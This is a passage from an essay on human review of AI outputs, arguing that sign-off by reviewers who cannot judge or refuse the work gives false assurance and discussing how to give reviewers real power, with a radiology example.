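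A signature from someone who can't judge the work can give false assurance. *Humanwashing* (2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it reassures buyers without saying what the human does. Citing the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, it warns that as models improve, adding a person may make results worse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a research result nobody has validated can look human-verified after a person has handled it.

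False assurance can do harm even if the reviewer changes nothing. Suppose 10% of reports are wrong, and clients catch half of those when they know nobody has reviewed them. Then 5% of reports do harm. If the firm adds a reviewer who approves everything, and clients stop checking because an expert has signed, the share doubles to 10%.

Defenders of human responsibility reply that this argument counts against empty review but not against responsibility itself. Deloitte-HKU Lab's *The Verification Shift* (2026) holds that a reviewer must understand the work well enough to challenge it, and that AI can help with the checking but can't take over the reviewer's responsibility. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls review without real power "fictional human oversight". It proposes that organisations guarantee a minimum time for safety-critical reviews, give reviewers the original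 evidence, and decide in advance which failures will stop a release.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers have real power. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* suggests recording how often they reject or correct outputs, why, and how long they take. It warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily good, which fits the evidence that people often overrule machines wrongly. The records also need to show how often the corrections were right.

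Both sides therefore object to having a person sign off on work she can neither judge nor refuse. They disagree about whether to remove her or give her the means to judge and refuse it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. According to the paper, help of this kind for systems beyond human ability must make errors easier to detect and must preserve the corrections people make. It is unknown whether anything can do this for a machine far more capable than its reviewers.

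An expert can reject a procedure more easily than she can reject an individual result. Suppose an AI reads scans better than any radiologist in a hospital. The head radiologist would probably lower its accuracy by overruling it on individual scans. She can still refuse to let the hospital use it on children if the developers tested it only on adults, and she can switch it off if missed cancers turn up more often than expected from its record. To do this, she has to understand the tests and the follow-up data and have the authority to act on them. A better machine could take over much of the monitoring, but people would still have to decide how many missed cancers are too many.
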